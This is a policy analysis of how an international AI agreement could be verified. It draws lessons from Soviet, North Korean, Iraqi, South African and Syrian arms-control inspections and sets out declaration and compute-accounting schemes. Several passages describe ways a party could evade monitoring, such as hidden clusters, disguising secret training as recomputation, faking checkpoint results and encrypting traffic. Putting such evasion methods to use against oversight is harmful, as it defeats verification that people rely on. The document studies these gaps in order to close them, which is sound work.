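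Whether the Soviet Union violated the treaty remains disputed. The Soviets argued that the transfers took place before the signing and that the three recipients were not parties to the treaty. The United States accused them of negotiating in bad faith, since all SS-23s were supposed to be declared and then destroyed. Hyde (1990), in *The SS-23 Issue*, adds that the United States probably could not verify the date of the transfers from its own intelligence. Henry Hyde was the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee and a critic of arms control, and some of his missile counts were provisional. But it is hard to dismiss his main complaint, that the United States would not have learned of the transfers if Eastern Europe's communist governments had not been opening up.

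*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failures in the strongest verification systems between the two powers, including the INF system. That is fair if the SS-23s did not violate the treaty and were too few to matter militarily. Still, the United States had checked the declaration at well over a hundred sites, and the whole system missed 72 undeclared missiles of a banned type for almost two years.

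Monitoring at Votkinsk under the INF Treaty ended on May 31, 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, and the treaty lapsed in August 2019 after the United States withdrew. Keeping inspectors at Votkinsk longer would probably not have exposed this missile, because the treaty allowed continuous monitoring only at ballistic missile plants.

### The samples that contradicted North Korea

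North Korea's first route to a bomb was plutonium. Uranium fuel produces plutonium in a reactor, and a reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel to extract the plutonium. North Korea had a small reactor and a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began inspecting both in 1992. In its first declaration to the agency, North Korea reported that it had extracted plutonium only once, in 1990, when it recovered about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods.

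The IAEA had begun to look harder for omissions after discovering in 1991 how much Iraq had hidden from it. Its inspectors took samples of North Korea's plutonium and waste and wiped surfaces in the reprocessing plant for traces. Laboratories could then date the extraction. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium and so resets the clock. If R is the ratio of americium-241 to the plutonium-241 that remains, the time since extraction is approximately:

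t = (14.3 years / ln 2) × ln(1 + R)

A ratio of 5% means that about one year has passed, and 16% means about three. If North Korea had extracted plutonium only once, all the samples should have given the same date. Instead they indicated extractions in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The isotopes in the plutonium also did not match those in the waste, so there had to be plutonium and waste that the inspectors had not seen.

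The samples proved the declaration wrong but could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. The United States supplied satellite pictures of two undeclared sites at Yongbyon that appeared to hold waste. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to both sites, but North Korea refused. The next month it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to make nuclear weapons, though it suspended the withdrawal in June. In 1994 it removed about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor without letting inspectors set aside the ones that would have helped them reconstruct the reactor's history. American intelligence agencies thought it more likely than not that North Korea already had enough plutonium for one or two bombs. Other analysts doubted it had extracted that much, and nobody outside the country has settled the question.

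The 1992 inspectors found evidence of undeclared work without leaving the declared buildings, because North Korea had used the same plant for the plutonium it reported and the plutonium it hid. An embedded observer might find similar evidence if a hidden AI program has to use the declared laboratory's equipment. But entries in a computer log are much easier to remove than physical traces.

### The plutonium freeze and the uranium route

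Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactor, reprocessing plant and fuel fabrication plant, and stopped building two larger reactors. In return, the United States promised to arrange for two modern power reactors and, until the first was finished, 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. A few IAEA inspectors at a time stayed at Yongbyon, backed by seals and cameras. Their work included monitoring the 8,000 spent fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for roughly five bombs. The agreement put off a full accounting of the 1992 discrepancy until the new reactors were well advanced, a stage they never reached.

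The inspectors confirmed that the freeze held for eight years. This was fairly easy to check because a running reactor gives off heat, spent fuel is intensely radioactive, and North Korea's only known working reactor and reprocessing plant were both at Yongbyon.

Uranium enrichment avoids all of this because it requires neither a reactor nor spent fuel. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to separate out the isotope that a bomb needs. A centrifuge hall uses little power and can fit in an ordinary industrial building. North Korea had promised South Korea in 1992 that it would not build enrichment plants, and the Agreed Framework referred to that promise, but the inspectors at Yongbyon had no authority to search the country for them. When American intelligence suspected a huge tunnel complex at Kumchang-ri in 1998, the United States had to negotiate a separate visit. Its team arrived in May 1999 and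 found empty tunnels that were unsuitable for a plutonium reactor or a reprocessing plant.

What outsiders knew about enrichment changed over more than a decade:

| When | What emerged | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | US agencies saw signs of interest in enrichment and of dealings with Pakistan | Whether North Korea had an actual program |
| October–November 2002 | US diplomats said that a North Korean official had admitted to a program; the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant | North Korea denied the admission, and the CIA did not publicly identify a site |
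| 2004–2006 | The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to helping North Korea; Pakistan's president wrote that Khan had sent nearly two dozen centrifuges | How North Korea got from a few samples to the thousands a plant needs |
| 2007 | A US intelligence official told the Senate that confidence in a production-scale program was only moderate | How far the work had advanced by 2002 |
| November 2010 | North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall at Yongbyon with about 2,000 centrifuges | Where it had developed and tested them |

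The CIA estimated in 2002 that the plant could produce uranium for two or more weapons a year by the middle of the decade. That now looks too confident, since nobody has shown that North Korea had a working plant so early. But the opposite claim, that the United States made up the program, has been hard to maintain since 2010. The North Korean hosts told the visitors that work on the hall had begun in April 2009. Few specialists believe a country could go from nothing to 2,000 installed centrifuges in a year and a half, so most of the development probably happened earlier and elsewhere. Many analysts suspect a site at Kangson, near Pyongyang, though they disagree about when it began to enrich uranium, if it did.

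The 2010 hall was in a building of the old fuel fabrication plant, which inspectors had monitored under the freeze. IAEA inspectors returned to Yongbyon in 2007, but North Korea expelled them again in April 2009, the month it said it began work on the hall. It seems to have put centrifuges in the most heavily monitored part of its nuclear program only after the inspectors had left.

The first expulsion followed the American accusation of 2002. In November the United States and its partners suspended the fuel oil shipments. In December North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and ordered the inspectors out, and they left on the last day of the year. It then restarted the reactor, extracted plutonium from the 8,000 rods and tested a bomb in October 2006. The inspectors' presence at Yongbyon had been useful because it gave the world confidence that those rods were not being used to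 make bombs, and because its end was an immediate and unmistakable warning, although nobody acted on it in time to stop the extraction.

Baker finds the same pattern across the older nuclear safeguards, which concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. However, the weapon programs involved came to light or ended before they produced a bomb.

### What must pass the observer in AI research

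Continuous presence is enough when the prohibited item has to pass the observer and the observer can recognize it. The miss rate can be written as:

miss rate = 1 − (chance that the item passes the observer × chance that the observer recognizes it)

Once CargoScan was running, inspectors at Votkinsk were likely to see and recognize a new SS-20 assembled there. They had no chance of seeing an SS-23 that had left years earlier. At Yongbyon, inspectors were likely to see plutonium from the known reactor but had no chance of seeing uranium from a plant elsewhere, however many inspectors the IAEA sent. A cheater can also choose a route around the observer, so whether another route exists and how hard it is to use matter more than how much work normally passes the observer.

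AI chips are the part of AI development most like missiles leaving a factory. Only a few plants can make the most advanced chips, so a monitor at the gate could record each one before its sale. Monitors stayed at Votkinsk under START, a treaty on long-range weapons, to record the unique identifier on every SS-25 and successor missile, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. But millions of AI chips have already left the factory, as the SS-23s had. Chips are also usually legal, unlike SS-20s, so the verifier has to know where they go and how they are used.

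A large training run needs a large cluster, but the verifier may not know about that cluster. On a known cluster, the proposed recorder of network traffic would work somewhat like CargoScan, since it would monitor what crosses the boundary without giving inspectors free access to the building. However, it would have to detect things far less conspicuous than a missile. Someone can carry out a copy of a model's weights on a pocket-sized drive or memorize a new training method.

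Violations are also harder to recognize in AI research. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the same cluster can train medical models and cyberweapons, so an inspector has to judge whether a capability is dangerous instead of checking whether a substance is present. At Votkinsk, inspectors could rely on a 20-centimeter difference, but only because the negotiators had written a rule that required such a difference. An AI agreement could likewise set measurable limits on exempt research. For example, if it allowed safety evaluations only up to a fixed amount of training, an observer could call a larger run a violation without having to prove its purpose. Such limits would make observers more useful at declared sites, but a hidden team would ignore the limits.

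Ideas and small experiments do not have to pass through a site that inspectors watch. The step most likely to do so is the final, very large training run, in which a developer turns its discoveries into a frontier model. If that run needs so many chips that no party could hide the data center, it would have to take place where inspectors are watching. Whether it does need that many depends on whether AI development continues to require large data centers, and whether they can be hidden depends on how well satellites and other methods can find them.

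If Alder's observer found an undeclared training method in such a run at headquarters, the discovery would resemble the IAEA's in 1992. But if the hidden team has enough chips to do the large run in its own city, the observer, like the later inspectors at Yongbyon, would correctly report that the declared projects are in order.

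## Testing whether a declaration is complete in Iraq, South Africa and Syria

Alder's observer will not find the third team by watching the first two, but a declaration gives the verifier another way to expose it. Without a required declaration, Alder could hide the program by saying nothing. When Alder signs a list of all its teams, sites and chips, it claims that it has no others, and a supplier's invoice, a power bill or a former employee's account can prove that claim false.

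A declaration also makes the omission itself a violation. The verifier only has to show that the third team exists and that Alder had a duty to list it. It does not have to prove that the team trained a forbidden model, which could take months of access to its code. The duty to list teams needs to be clear, though, or the parties may never agree on whether there was a violation, as happened with the Soviet SS-23s.

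Lying gets harder as the required list gets longer, because the entries have to agree with one another. If Alder leaves out the third team's chips, it must also hide the money that paid for them, the engineers who run them and the electricity they use. Most of these also appear in somebody else's records. Still, a false declaration can stand for years if nobody can check it. Iraq, South Africa and Syria all gave inspectors declarations that left out important parts of their weapons programs, though South Africa may not have been required to include them.

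### Iraq's undeclared uranium enrichment

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, near Baghdad, twice a year to check that the country still had the nuclear material it had declared. The most sensitive material was highly enriched uranium fuel for two research reactors. According to Thome (1992), a former member of the IAEA team that later investigated Iraq, the agency knew only what it had learned from these inspections. In a dialogue recorded by PNNL, an American national laboratory, one participant recalls that inspectors went under heavy escort to only two or three facilities at Tuwaitha. Earth banks 30 to 40 meters high kept them from knowing what was happening behind them.

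After the war, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear program and open it to inspection. Iraq's declaration of April 27, 1991 listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a uranium plant at Al Qaim. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it omitted two uranium processing plants at Al Jesira, enrichment facilities at Tarmiya and Al Sharqat, and weapons development sites at Al Atheer and Al Qa Qaa. Iraq had chosen to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, which bend the paths of light and heavy uranium atoms by different amounts. It had done some of the research at Tuwaitha, which inspectors visited every six months. It had also secretly irradiated undeclared uranium in one of the inspected reactors and extracted a few grams of plutonium.

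Inspectors found the declared fuel intact in 1991, and a United Nations document records that 68 fresh fuel assemblies enriched to 80% and ten enriched to 36% later left the country. The earlier inspections had therefore established that the declaration was correct about the fuel, but the IAEA had learned nothing from this about the electromagnets.

Even the reactor fuel that the IAEA was inspecting was less secure than it had seemed. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, the general who had run Iraq's weapons programs, defected to Jordan. Iraqi officials then told the IAEA that he had ordered them to withhold information, and they described a crash program that Iraq had begun shortly after invading Kuwait in August 1990. Iraq planned to extract enough uranium for a bomb from the fuel, without waiting for its enrichment plants, but the Gulf War ended the program. Inspections were six months apart,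 so Iraq could have done much of the work before inspectors noticed that the fuel was missing.

The IAEA asked Iraq for a "Full, Final, and Complete Declaration" in November 1995. Iraq's account, which the IAEA circulated, dates the draft to March 1996 and the final text to that September. Iraq then added clarifications until August 1997. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, the agency concluded that it had accounted for all the nuclear material that mattered to the weapons program and saw no indication that Iraq had succeeded in making a weapon. Reaching these conclusions took about six years, even though Iraq had been defeated and had to give inspectors access that few governments would grant voluntarily.

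### What the Additional Protocol changed

The IAEA already had the legal right to check that a country had declared all its nuclear material, but in practice it had mostly checked the material that countries declared. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* traces the system's reform to the agency's experiences in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea. In May 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that countries can add to their existing safeguards agreements.

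Besides declaring its nuclear material, a country that adopts the protocol has to describe each building on a nuclear site, enrichment research that uses no nuclear material, workshops that make centrifuge parts, exports of certain equipment, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. To hide the electromagnet research at Tuwaitha under these rules, Iraq would have had to describe each building involved falsely, rather than just leave the buildings off a list of nuclear material. Inspectors already at Tuwaitha could have asked to enter any of these buildings at two hours' notice, and wiped surfaces for traces of uranium.

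Tarmiya would have been harder, because nothing required inspectors to be nearby. The protocol lets the IAEA request access to undeclared places to resolve a question about a declaration or an inconsistency in it, normally at 24 hours' notice. The agency therefore needs a reason to suspect a place before it can go there, and it may never have one for a plant that appears in nobody's records. The protocol is also voluntary, so a government planning to cheat can decline to sign. Refusing would attract attention, but inspectors would gain no new rights.

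### Growth medium and Iraq's biological weapons

Iraq also had to declare any biological weapons program after the war. It told the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which inspected everything except the nuclear work, that it had done only small-scale military research. One plant, at Al Hakam in the desert southwest of Baghdad, had equipment that could grow bacteria in large quantities. Iraq said the plant made animal feed. UNSCOM inspectors visited it repeatedly but could not prove otherwise, because much of the same equipment can produce either animal feed or bacteria for weapons.

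The evidence against Iraq's story came mainly from trade records. Bacteria grow in a nutrient mixture called growth medium, which hospitals use in small amounts to identify infections. UNSCOM learned from supplier countries that Iraq had imported close to 40 tonnes of it in the late 1980s. Iraq said the medium was for hospitals, but its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. Iraq had also bought it in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, while hospitals normally buy small packs because medium spoils soon after the container is opened.

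UNSCOM then compared what Iraq had imported with what it could still show or explain:

medium unaccounted for = medium imported − medium still in stock − medium legitimately used or lost

The result was about 17 tonnes of medium, at least 85 years' supply for the hospitals. Iraqi officials said much of it had gone to provincial hospitals and disappeared in the riots after the war, but they could not document this convincingly. In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council that Iraq had failed to account for the medium and that the likely use was biological weapons. Iraq wanted the Council to lift the economic sanctions on it, which the Council would not do without a favorable report from UNSCOM. On July 1, 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin in bulk at Al Hakam, but it still denied having put them into weapons.

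Hussein Kamel defected about five weeks later, and in August Iraq admitted that it had filled more than 150 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. The missing growth medium had already helped force Iraq to admit producing the agents, although accounts often credit Kamel with exposing the whole program. His defection led it to disclose the weapons. Accounting for growth medium could not have revealed the number of warheads, but inspectors might have had trouble using a defector's claims if they had known nothing about the medium.

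The same method later contributed to a serious mistake. Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 and kept poor records of doing so, so inspectors could not account for them. In 2002 and 2003, the United States and Britain treated unexplained quantities as evidence that Iraq still had weapons. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles. A discrepancy shows that a declaration, or the records behind it, must be wrong somewhere, but not whether the missing item is hidden, was used up years ago, or never existed.

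### How the IAEA audited South Africa's uranium

South Africa gave inspectors far more help than Iraq did. It had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It signed a safeguards agreement that September and submitted an inventory of its nuclear material and facilities, without mentioning the bombs. The treaty may not have required it to reveal a program it had already ended. The head of its Atomic Energy Corporation later said the government had feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

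The IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that South Africa's nuclear inventory was complete. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how a team of senior safeguards staff did this between December 1991 and August 1992. The team met South African officials three times in South Africa and twice in Vienna, while inspectors audited records at the plants. South Africa first offered the operating records of its pilot enrichment plant, which had produced highly enriched uranium from January 1978 to November 1989. The team found these insufficient, and South Africa then added accounting records, electricity data, figures for a second enrichment plant, the history of its uranium imports, and its own yearly estimates of missing material.

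Safeguards agreements require countries to keep such records for only five years, but South Africa had not destroyed its records, which went back to the mid-1970s. There were too many to read in full, so the team checked a random selection for consistency and studied the periods when production had risen or fallen.

The central test was a balance of uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates in the product. Less of it remains in the waste stream of depleted uranium, but the total stays the same:

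U-235 in the feed = U-235 in the product + U-235 in the depleted uranium + losses

If the feed contained more uranium-235 than all the known material combined, the plant might have made undeclared product. The team found such apparent discrepancies at both enrichment plants, but the corporation had measured its depleted uranium poorly because the material was worth little.

Suppose a plant reports turning 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, into about 460 kilograms of bomb-grade product and 99.5 tonnes of depleted uranium at 0.30%. If the depleted uranium is really at 0.27%, the operator's records overstate its uranium-235 content by about 30 kilograms. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a first bomb. An error of a few hundredths of a percentage point in measuring the waste could therefore hide the loss of enough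 material for a bomb, or make it look as if that much were missing.

So the team looked for evidence that did not depend on measuring the waste. An enrichment plant that had made much more than its owner declared should have used more electricity or run for longer. The team compared the pilot plant's electricity use with records of when each stage was available, the operating settings, and what went in and came out. These records agreed with one another and with the declared production. However, the electricity data began only in 1980, so the team could not use them to check the first 19 months of highly enriched uranium production, before technical problems stopped the plant in August 1979. South Africa also withheld the identities of some foreign suppliers, so the team did not see the shipping documents for those imports.

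The team could visit every place it asked to see. One was a military target range at Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert, where it found a corrugated metal building with a large concrete ramp on the floor. Officials said the air force used the building for storage and as a workshop. The team took samples and found no evidence of nuclear testing. South Africa had indeed never tested a bomb there, but the country had drilled deep shafts for tests, and one of them was under the building.

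In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had found "no evidence" that South Africa's inventory was incomplete, but it qualified this by citing the difficulty of judging fifteen years of historical data and the quality of the original accounts. South Africa had not disclosed its past weapons program. Inspectors already suspected there had been one, partly because the country had honestly declared a stock of weapon-grade uranium metal so large that a civilian program would have had little use for it.

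President F. W. de Klerk revealed South Africa's nuclear bombs in March 1993. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, by Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, describes what followed. By that September, the agency had tallied the material that had gone through the weapons program and could conclude that the amount of highly enriched uranium the pilot plant could have made matched the original inventory. It still had work to do on low enriched uranium. South Africa adopted the Additional Protocol in 2002, and the IAEA first included it among the countries with no indication of undeclared nuclear activity in its statement for 2010. That was 19 years after the first declaration, though the inspectors were not searching the whole time and part of the delay came from South Africa's lateness in adopting the protocol.

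The South African audit is probably the most favorable case for using records to test whether a declaration is complete. The plants were few and known, most of the records had survived, and the government wanted inspectors to believe it. Even so, after its first nine months the agency still had two unexplained discrepancies and did not officially know about six dismantled bombs.

### What Syria left out

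Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed more than a thousand people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, oversaw their removal and destruction. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that other countries destroyed all the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014, and that OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

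Yet the OPCW has never accepted Syria's declaration as accurate and complete. It has raised 26 issues since 2014, and 19 were still open in May 2026. Those 19 involve potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions. Some of the doubts came from checking what Syria had declared. For example, Syria stated that one of its production facilities had never made chemical weapons, but inspectors concluded in 2020 from samples and other information that it had produced nerve agents or filled weapons with them.

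OPCW investigators also found that the Syrian air force had used sarin in March 2017, three years after the declared stockpile left the country. Syria must have either kept some sarin back in 2014 or made more since then, and both would have been violations. In July 2020 the OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used in the attacks. Syria did not comply, and in 2021 the member states suspended some of its rights in the organization. Anyone who trusted the inspectors now knew that the declaration was false, but they still did not know where the remaining weapons were.

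The Assad government fell in December 2024, and its successors let the inspectors in. In March and April 2025 they visited a dozen sites in and around Damascus, including facilities of the state's main weapons research center, as Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025) reports. The declared sites turned out to be a small part of the problem:

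| Measure | OPCW count, May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Declared locations related to chemical weapons | 26 |
| Additional suspected locations | More than 100 |
| Locations visited since March 2025 | More than 20 |
| Visited locations that Syria may have had to declare | At least 4 |
| Samples collected | 19 |

The count of suspected locations is based on information the OPCW has received, so it will include some false leads. The inspectors did not choose their destinations at random, and they had not finished analyzing what they found. The true number of declarable sites among 100 locations could therefore easily be higher or lower than the estimate of about 20 that comes from scaling up four in roughly 20.

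Samples from buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. At another site, near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after Syria had reported the site to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. In May 2026 a team visited high-priority undeclared sites in the north and center of the country and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

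Syria amended its declaration in June. Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* reports that the amendment added a production facility, a chemical for making nerve agents, empty munitions, and storage sites at Al-Qutayfah and Homs. Follow-up inspections found the new inventory accurate, according to Europa Press' *La ONU anuncia que Siria ha empezado a destruir armas químicas*. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision in Syria since 2014.

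Those bombs were empty, so they are little evidence about the chemical agents that may still be missing. An American diplomat quoted in Anews' *Syria announces 1st chemical materials destruction since fall of Assad regime* (2026) placed the items for destruction in Category 3, the convention's class for unfilled munitions and equipment. Inspectors are still finding more items. In early November 2026, they identified equipment probably involved in producing or using chemical weapons, according to *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة*, a report by the Syrian state news agency SANA.

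Russia, Assad's longtime ally, rejects parts of this account. The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) reports that Russia's ambassador accused the OPCW of politicizing the investigation and dragging it out for more than a decade. He also demanded clear evidence for its findings against the former government. The new government has an interest in blaming its predecessor, but the inspectors are unlikely to have invented the omissions, since they found the bombs, Syria declared them, and both watched their destruction.

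While Assad was in power, inspectors could show that Syria's declaration contained errors, but they could not search the country for what the declaration omitted. They learned much more after a new government gave them access to documents, former weapons experts and undeclared sites. Negotiators of an AI agreement cannot rely on a change of government, so they would have to secure some of that access in advance, while each party still wants the other to accept the same obligation.

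### What an AI declaration would have to list

A declaration that named only Alder's two projects would give the verifier almost nothing to contradict. The South African audit worked because separate records described the same activity from different sides. An AI declaration would need at least five connected lists:

| Entry | What Alder would have to declare | What the verifier could compare it with |
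|---|---|---|
| Sites | Every building with AI computing equipment above a threshold, including rented and disused space, and its power capacity | Utility records, satellite images and visits |
| Chips | Type, serial number, location and owner; every purchase, sale, transfer and loss | Makers' and sellers' records, and physical counts |
| Staff | People who design, train or run advanced models, where they work, and when they join or leave | Payrolls, tax records and interviews |
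| Projects | Purpose, people, training runs and resulting models, including abandoned projects | Plans, code, logs and saved models |
| Spending | Chips, rented computing, electricity, salaries and contractors, by project and site | Bank records, suppliers' accounts and independent audits |

The connections between the lists matter more than their length. Each chip should belong to a site, each site should have projects, and each project should have people and a budget. If Alder's accounts showed payments to an electricity company in the second city, where it had declared no site, the verifier could ask for an explanation without knowing about the third team. If Alder paid through another company, that company would have to hide the cost in its own accounts and have its own explanation for the chips. The lists should therefore cover contractors, affiliates and government programs as well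 as the laboratory that hosts the observers.

An AI agreement should require as much detail about data centers as the Additional Protocol requires about nuclear sites. At Tuwaitha, Iraq did undeclared research near its declared reactors, so an AI declaration should describe every hall in a data center, not just the machines that run exempt projects. Alder should also have to declare in writing that it has no other sites or chips above the threshold. Finding a hidden cluster would then prove a violation, even before anyone worked out what the cluster had computed.

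Each party would also have to preserve its records from an agreed date before the agreement, because a party that knows restrictions are coming can move chips and people before they take effect. South Africa's old electricity data survived by luck. AI laboratories have less reason to keep logs for fifteen years and could easily alter them. The verifier could ask Alder to deposit encrypted copies with a neutral body, which would open them only if a question arose. This would stop Alder from later changing its records to fit a new explanation, but not from depositing false ones.

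A complete register of chips and data centers would help a rival plan sabotage or an attack, and a list of leading researchers would help its intelligence agencies choose whom to recruit. Governments would probably want to leave out military AI programs for this reason. But that exclusion would create the easiest place to hide forbidden work, since a state could move Alder's third team into a defense ministry and lawfully leave it undeclared. States could reduce the security risk without omitting the most sensitive entries by sharing them only with the verifier's inspectors, or by declaring totals first and details when questions arise.

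An honest party will also make mistakes. Large laboratories replace broken chips, lend staff to one another and record the same expense in different ways, so some entries will disagree even if nobody is cheating. The agreement should give parties a period to correct their first declarations without penalty and set deadlines for answering later questions. Otherwise the verifier will either treat every discrepancy as a sign of cheating, as the United States and Britain did with Iraq, or leave serious ones unresolved for years, as happened with Syria. Parties should still have to support their corrections with evidence. If Alder says that 2,000 missing chips failed and were scrapped, it should have to produce the chips or the recycler's records.

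The comparison with nuclear and biological material has limits. Bacteria use up growth medium, but a chip can do declared work one day and forbidden work the next, so counting chips is no substitute for compute accounting. A state could also lawfully leave out clusters below the threshold, so small experiments could continue without making its declaration false. And if a state secretly kept a site with chips bought before anybody tracked them, paid for them from a secret budget and hired staff who had never worked at a declared laboratory, none of the five lists would contain an obvious gap. The declaration would be false from the start, but the verifier would need evidence from outside the lists to prove it.

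## Accounting for AI chips and the work they do

The verifier needs both compute accounting, which covers the hours that known chips run, and *chip tracking*, which follows all chips from factory to data center so that missing ones show up. A secret job on the chips at Alder's headquarters would leave hours that no declared job explains. Compute accounting would not cover the third team's chips in the other city, so only chip tracking could reveal that they are missing.

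Baker and colleagues considered counting things other than chips, but electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms and data take up too little space to find. Chips are specialized, expensive and bulky enough to count.

### What the draft treaty requires

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides for accounting of both AI chips and the work they do. Any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Each party has 120 days to find these clusters and give the treaty's technical body a register of their locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, which the party must then update at least every 90 days. Owners keep their chips, but those with clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely. Data centers with more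 than 10,000 H100-equivalents can mostly stay where they are.

The 120 days look optimistic, because the draft's own plan for finding chips allows two years to register the smallest clusters. Clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents are expected to be registered on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Since most chips are in large clusters, most of the computing power would still be registered early.

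The limit of 16 comes from the treaty's limits on training:

| Operations in one run | Rule | Time 16 H100s would need |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No report or approval | About a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The party submits its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors on site approve the run in writing | A week to two years |
| Above 10^23, if the run further trains a finished model | Prohibited | More than 10 weeks |
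| Above 10^24 | Prohibited | More than two years |

The limit of 10^23 operations is mainly meant for models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations each, and anyone can download many of them. The treaty cannot undo their release, but it can limit how much anyone improves them.

### A month at Alder's headquarters

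Suppose Alder's headquarters has 10,000 H100s. Over a 30-day month of 720 hours, they provide 7.2 million chip-hours. Alder's declared jobs account for 6.6 million of these, and the chips are idle for another 0.4 million.

missing chip-hours = total − declared jobs − idle time = 7.2 − 6.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 million

The missing hours are less than 3% of the total, but they equal about 278 chips running all month. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about 40% of an H100's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the missing work comes to:

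200,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 3 × 10^23 operations

This is almost 30 times the threshold for monitoring and a bit less than a third of the amount the treaty prohibits outright. A new model trained in those hours would have needed approval before the run began. If Alder had used them to improve an existing model, the run would have used almost three times the limit of 10^23, which would have been illegal even with inspectors watching, unless the technical body had granted an exception.

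The result depends on the assumed speed. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at about 10^15 operations per second. At that speed, the same hours would allow 7 × 10^23 operations. If Alder hid that many hours every month, it would pass 10^24 operations in the second month at this speed and in the fourth at the slower one. Developers can pause a run and resume it from a checkpoint, so the verifier has to add up missing hours over many months.

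A gap like this does not prove that Alder cheated. A run may have crashed and restarted, a technician may have forgotten to log maintenance, or a job may have run more slowly than its engineers expected.

### How to measure the hours

The total of 7.2 million is the easiest figure to check. Inspectors count the chips, and an electricity meter on each server shows when its chips are working or idle. Inspectors also have to check that nobody has tampered with the meters or installed a hidden power cable or an unmetered generator.

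The 6.6 million is much harder, because the verifier has to estimate how long each declared job should have taken. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this. The simplest is to assume that Alder ran its jobs efficiently:

chip-hours accounted for = operations in the declared job ÷ (top speed per hour × share of top speed achieved)

A declared job of 10^23 operations takes H100s about 69,000 chip-hours at 40% of top speed and about 56,000 at 50%. If Alder reports 69,000 and the verifier thinks a competent team would reach 50%, almost 14,000 hours are in dispute. That is enough for 2 × 10^22 operations of secret work, but Alder may simply have written slow code. The share of top speed a good team can reach varies a great deal with the type of job and the hardware, and Baker and colleagues expect significant error even after careful modeling.

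The second method estimates the chips' work from the electricity they use. The verifier multiplies the chips' measured power draw by the time and by the number of operations a chip performs per unit of energy, then compares the result with the operations in the declared jobs. But energy efficiency changes with the kind of arithmetic, the amount of data moved in and out of memory, the clock speed and the temperature. When Meta trained Llama 3, its throughput rose and fell by 1–2% with the time of day. Training software also often recalculates intermediate results to save memory, so a cheat could pass off secret work as recalculation. The verifier would have to limit how much recalculation it accepts, which would make some honest jobs less efficient.

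In the third method, the verifier compares power use or network traffic over time with the pattern the declared job should produce. The verifier could learn that pattern by running the job on similar chips of its own. Nobody has established that this method would catch a developer who ran the declared job in fewer hours while imitating its normal pattern.

All three methods fail if the declared jobs are invented, because Alder could account for the missing 0.2 million hours by declaring a job that never ran. The verifier can check for this by rerunning random segments of a declared training run from saved checkpoints and comparing the results, which should roughly match. Researchers have found ways to fake results that pass such checks, so further tests are necessary.

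Recording network traffic would provide separate evidence. A device that copies a random sample of the data passing between servers could reveal communication that no declared job explains. But recording all the traffic between individual chips would require manufacturers to redesign proprietary hardware, some of which comes in the same package as the chip. Recordings are also useless if the traffic is encrypted and the operator does not share the key.

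Baker and colleagues find a plausible answer to every problem they identify, but warn that without much more research and testing, a party could probably get around the technical measures. Power meters and chip counts already exist, but using meter readings to determine reliably what the chips computed is still unproven.

### How accurate the account has to be

The error that the verifier can tolerate depends on the size of the data center:

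largest tolerable error = training limit ÷ operations the whole site could perform in the period

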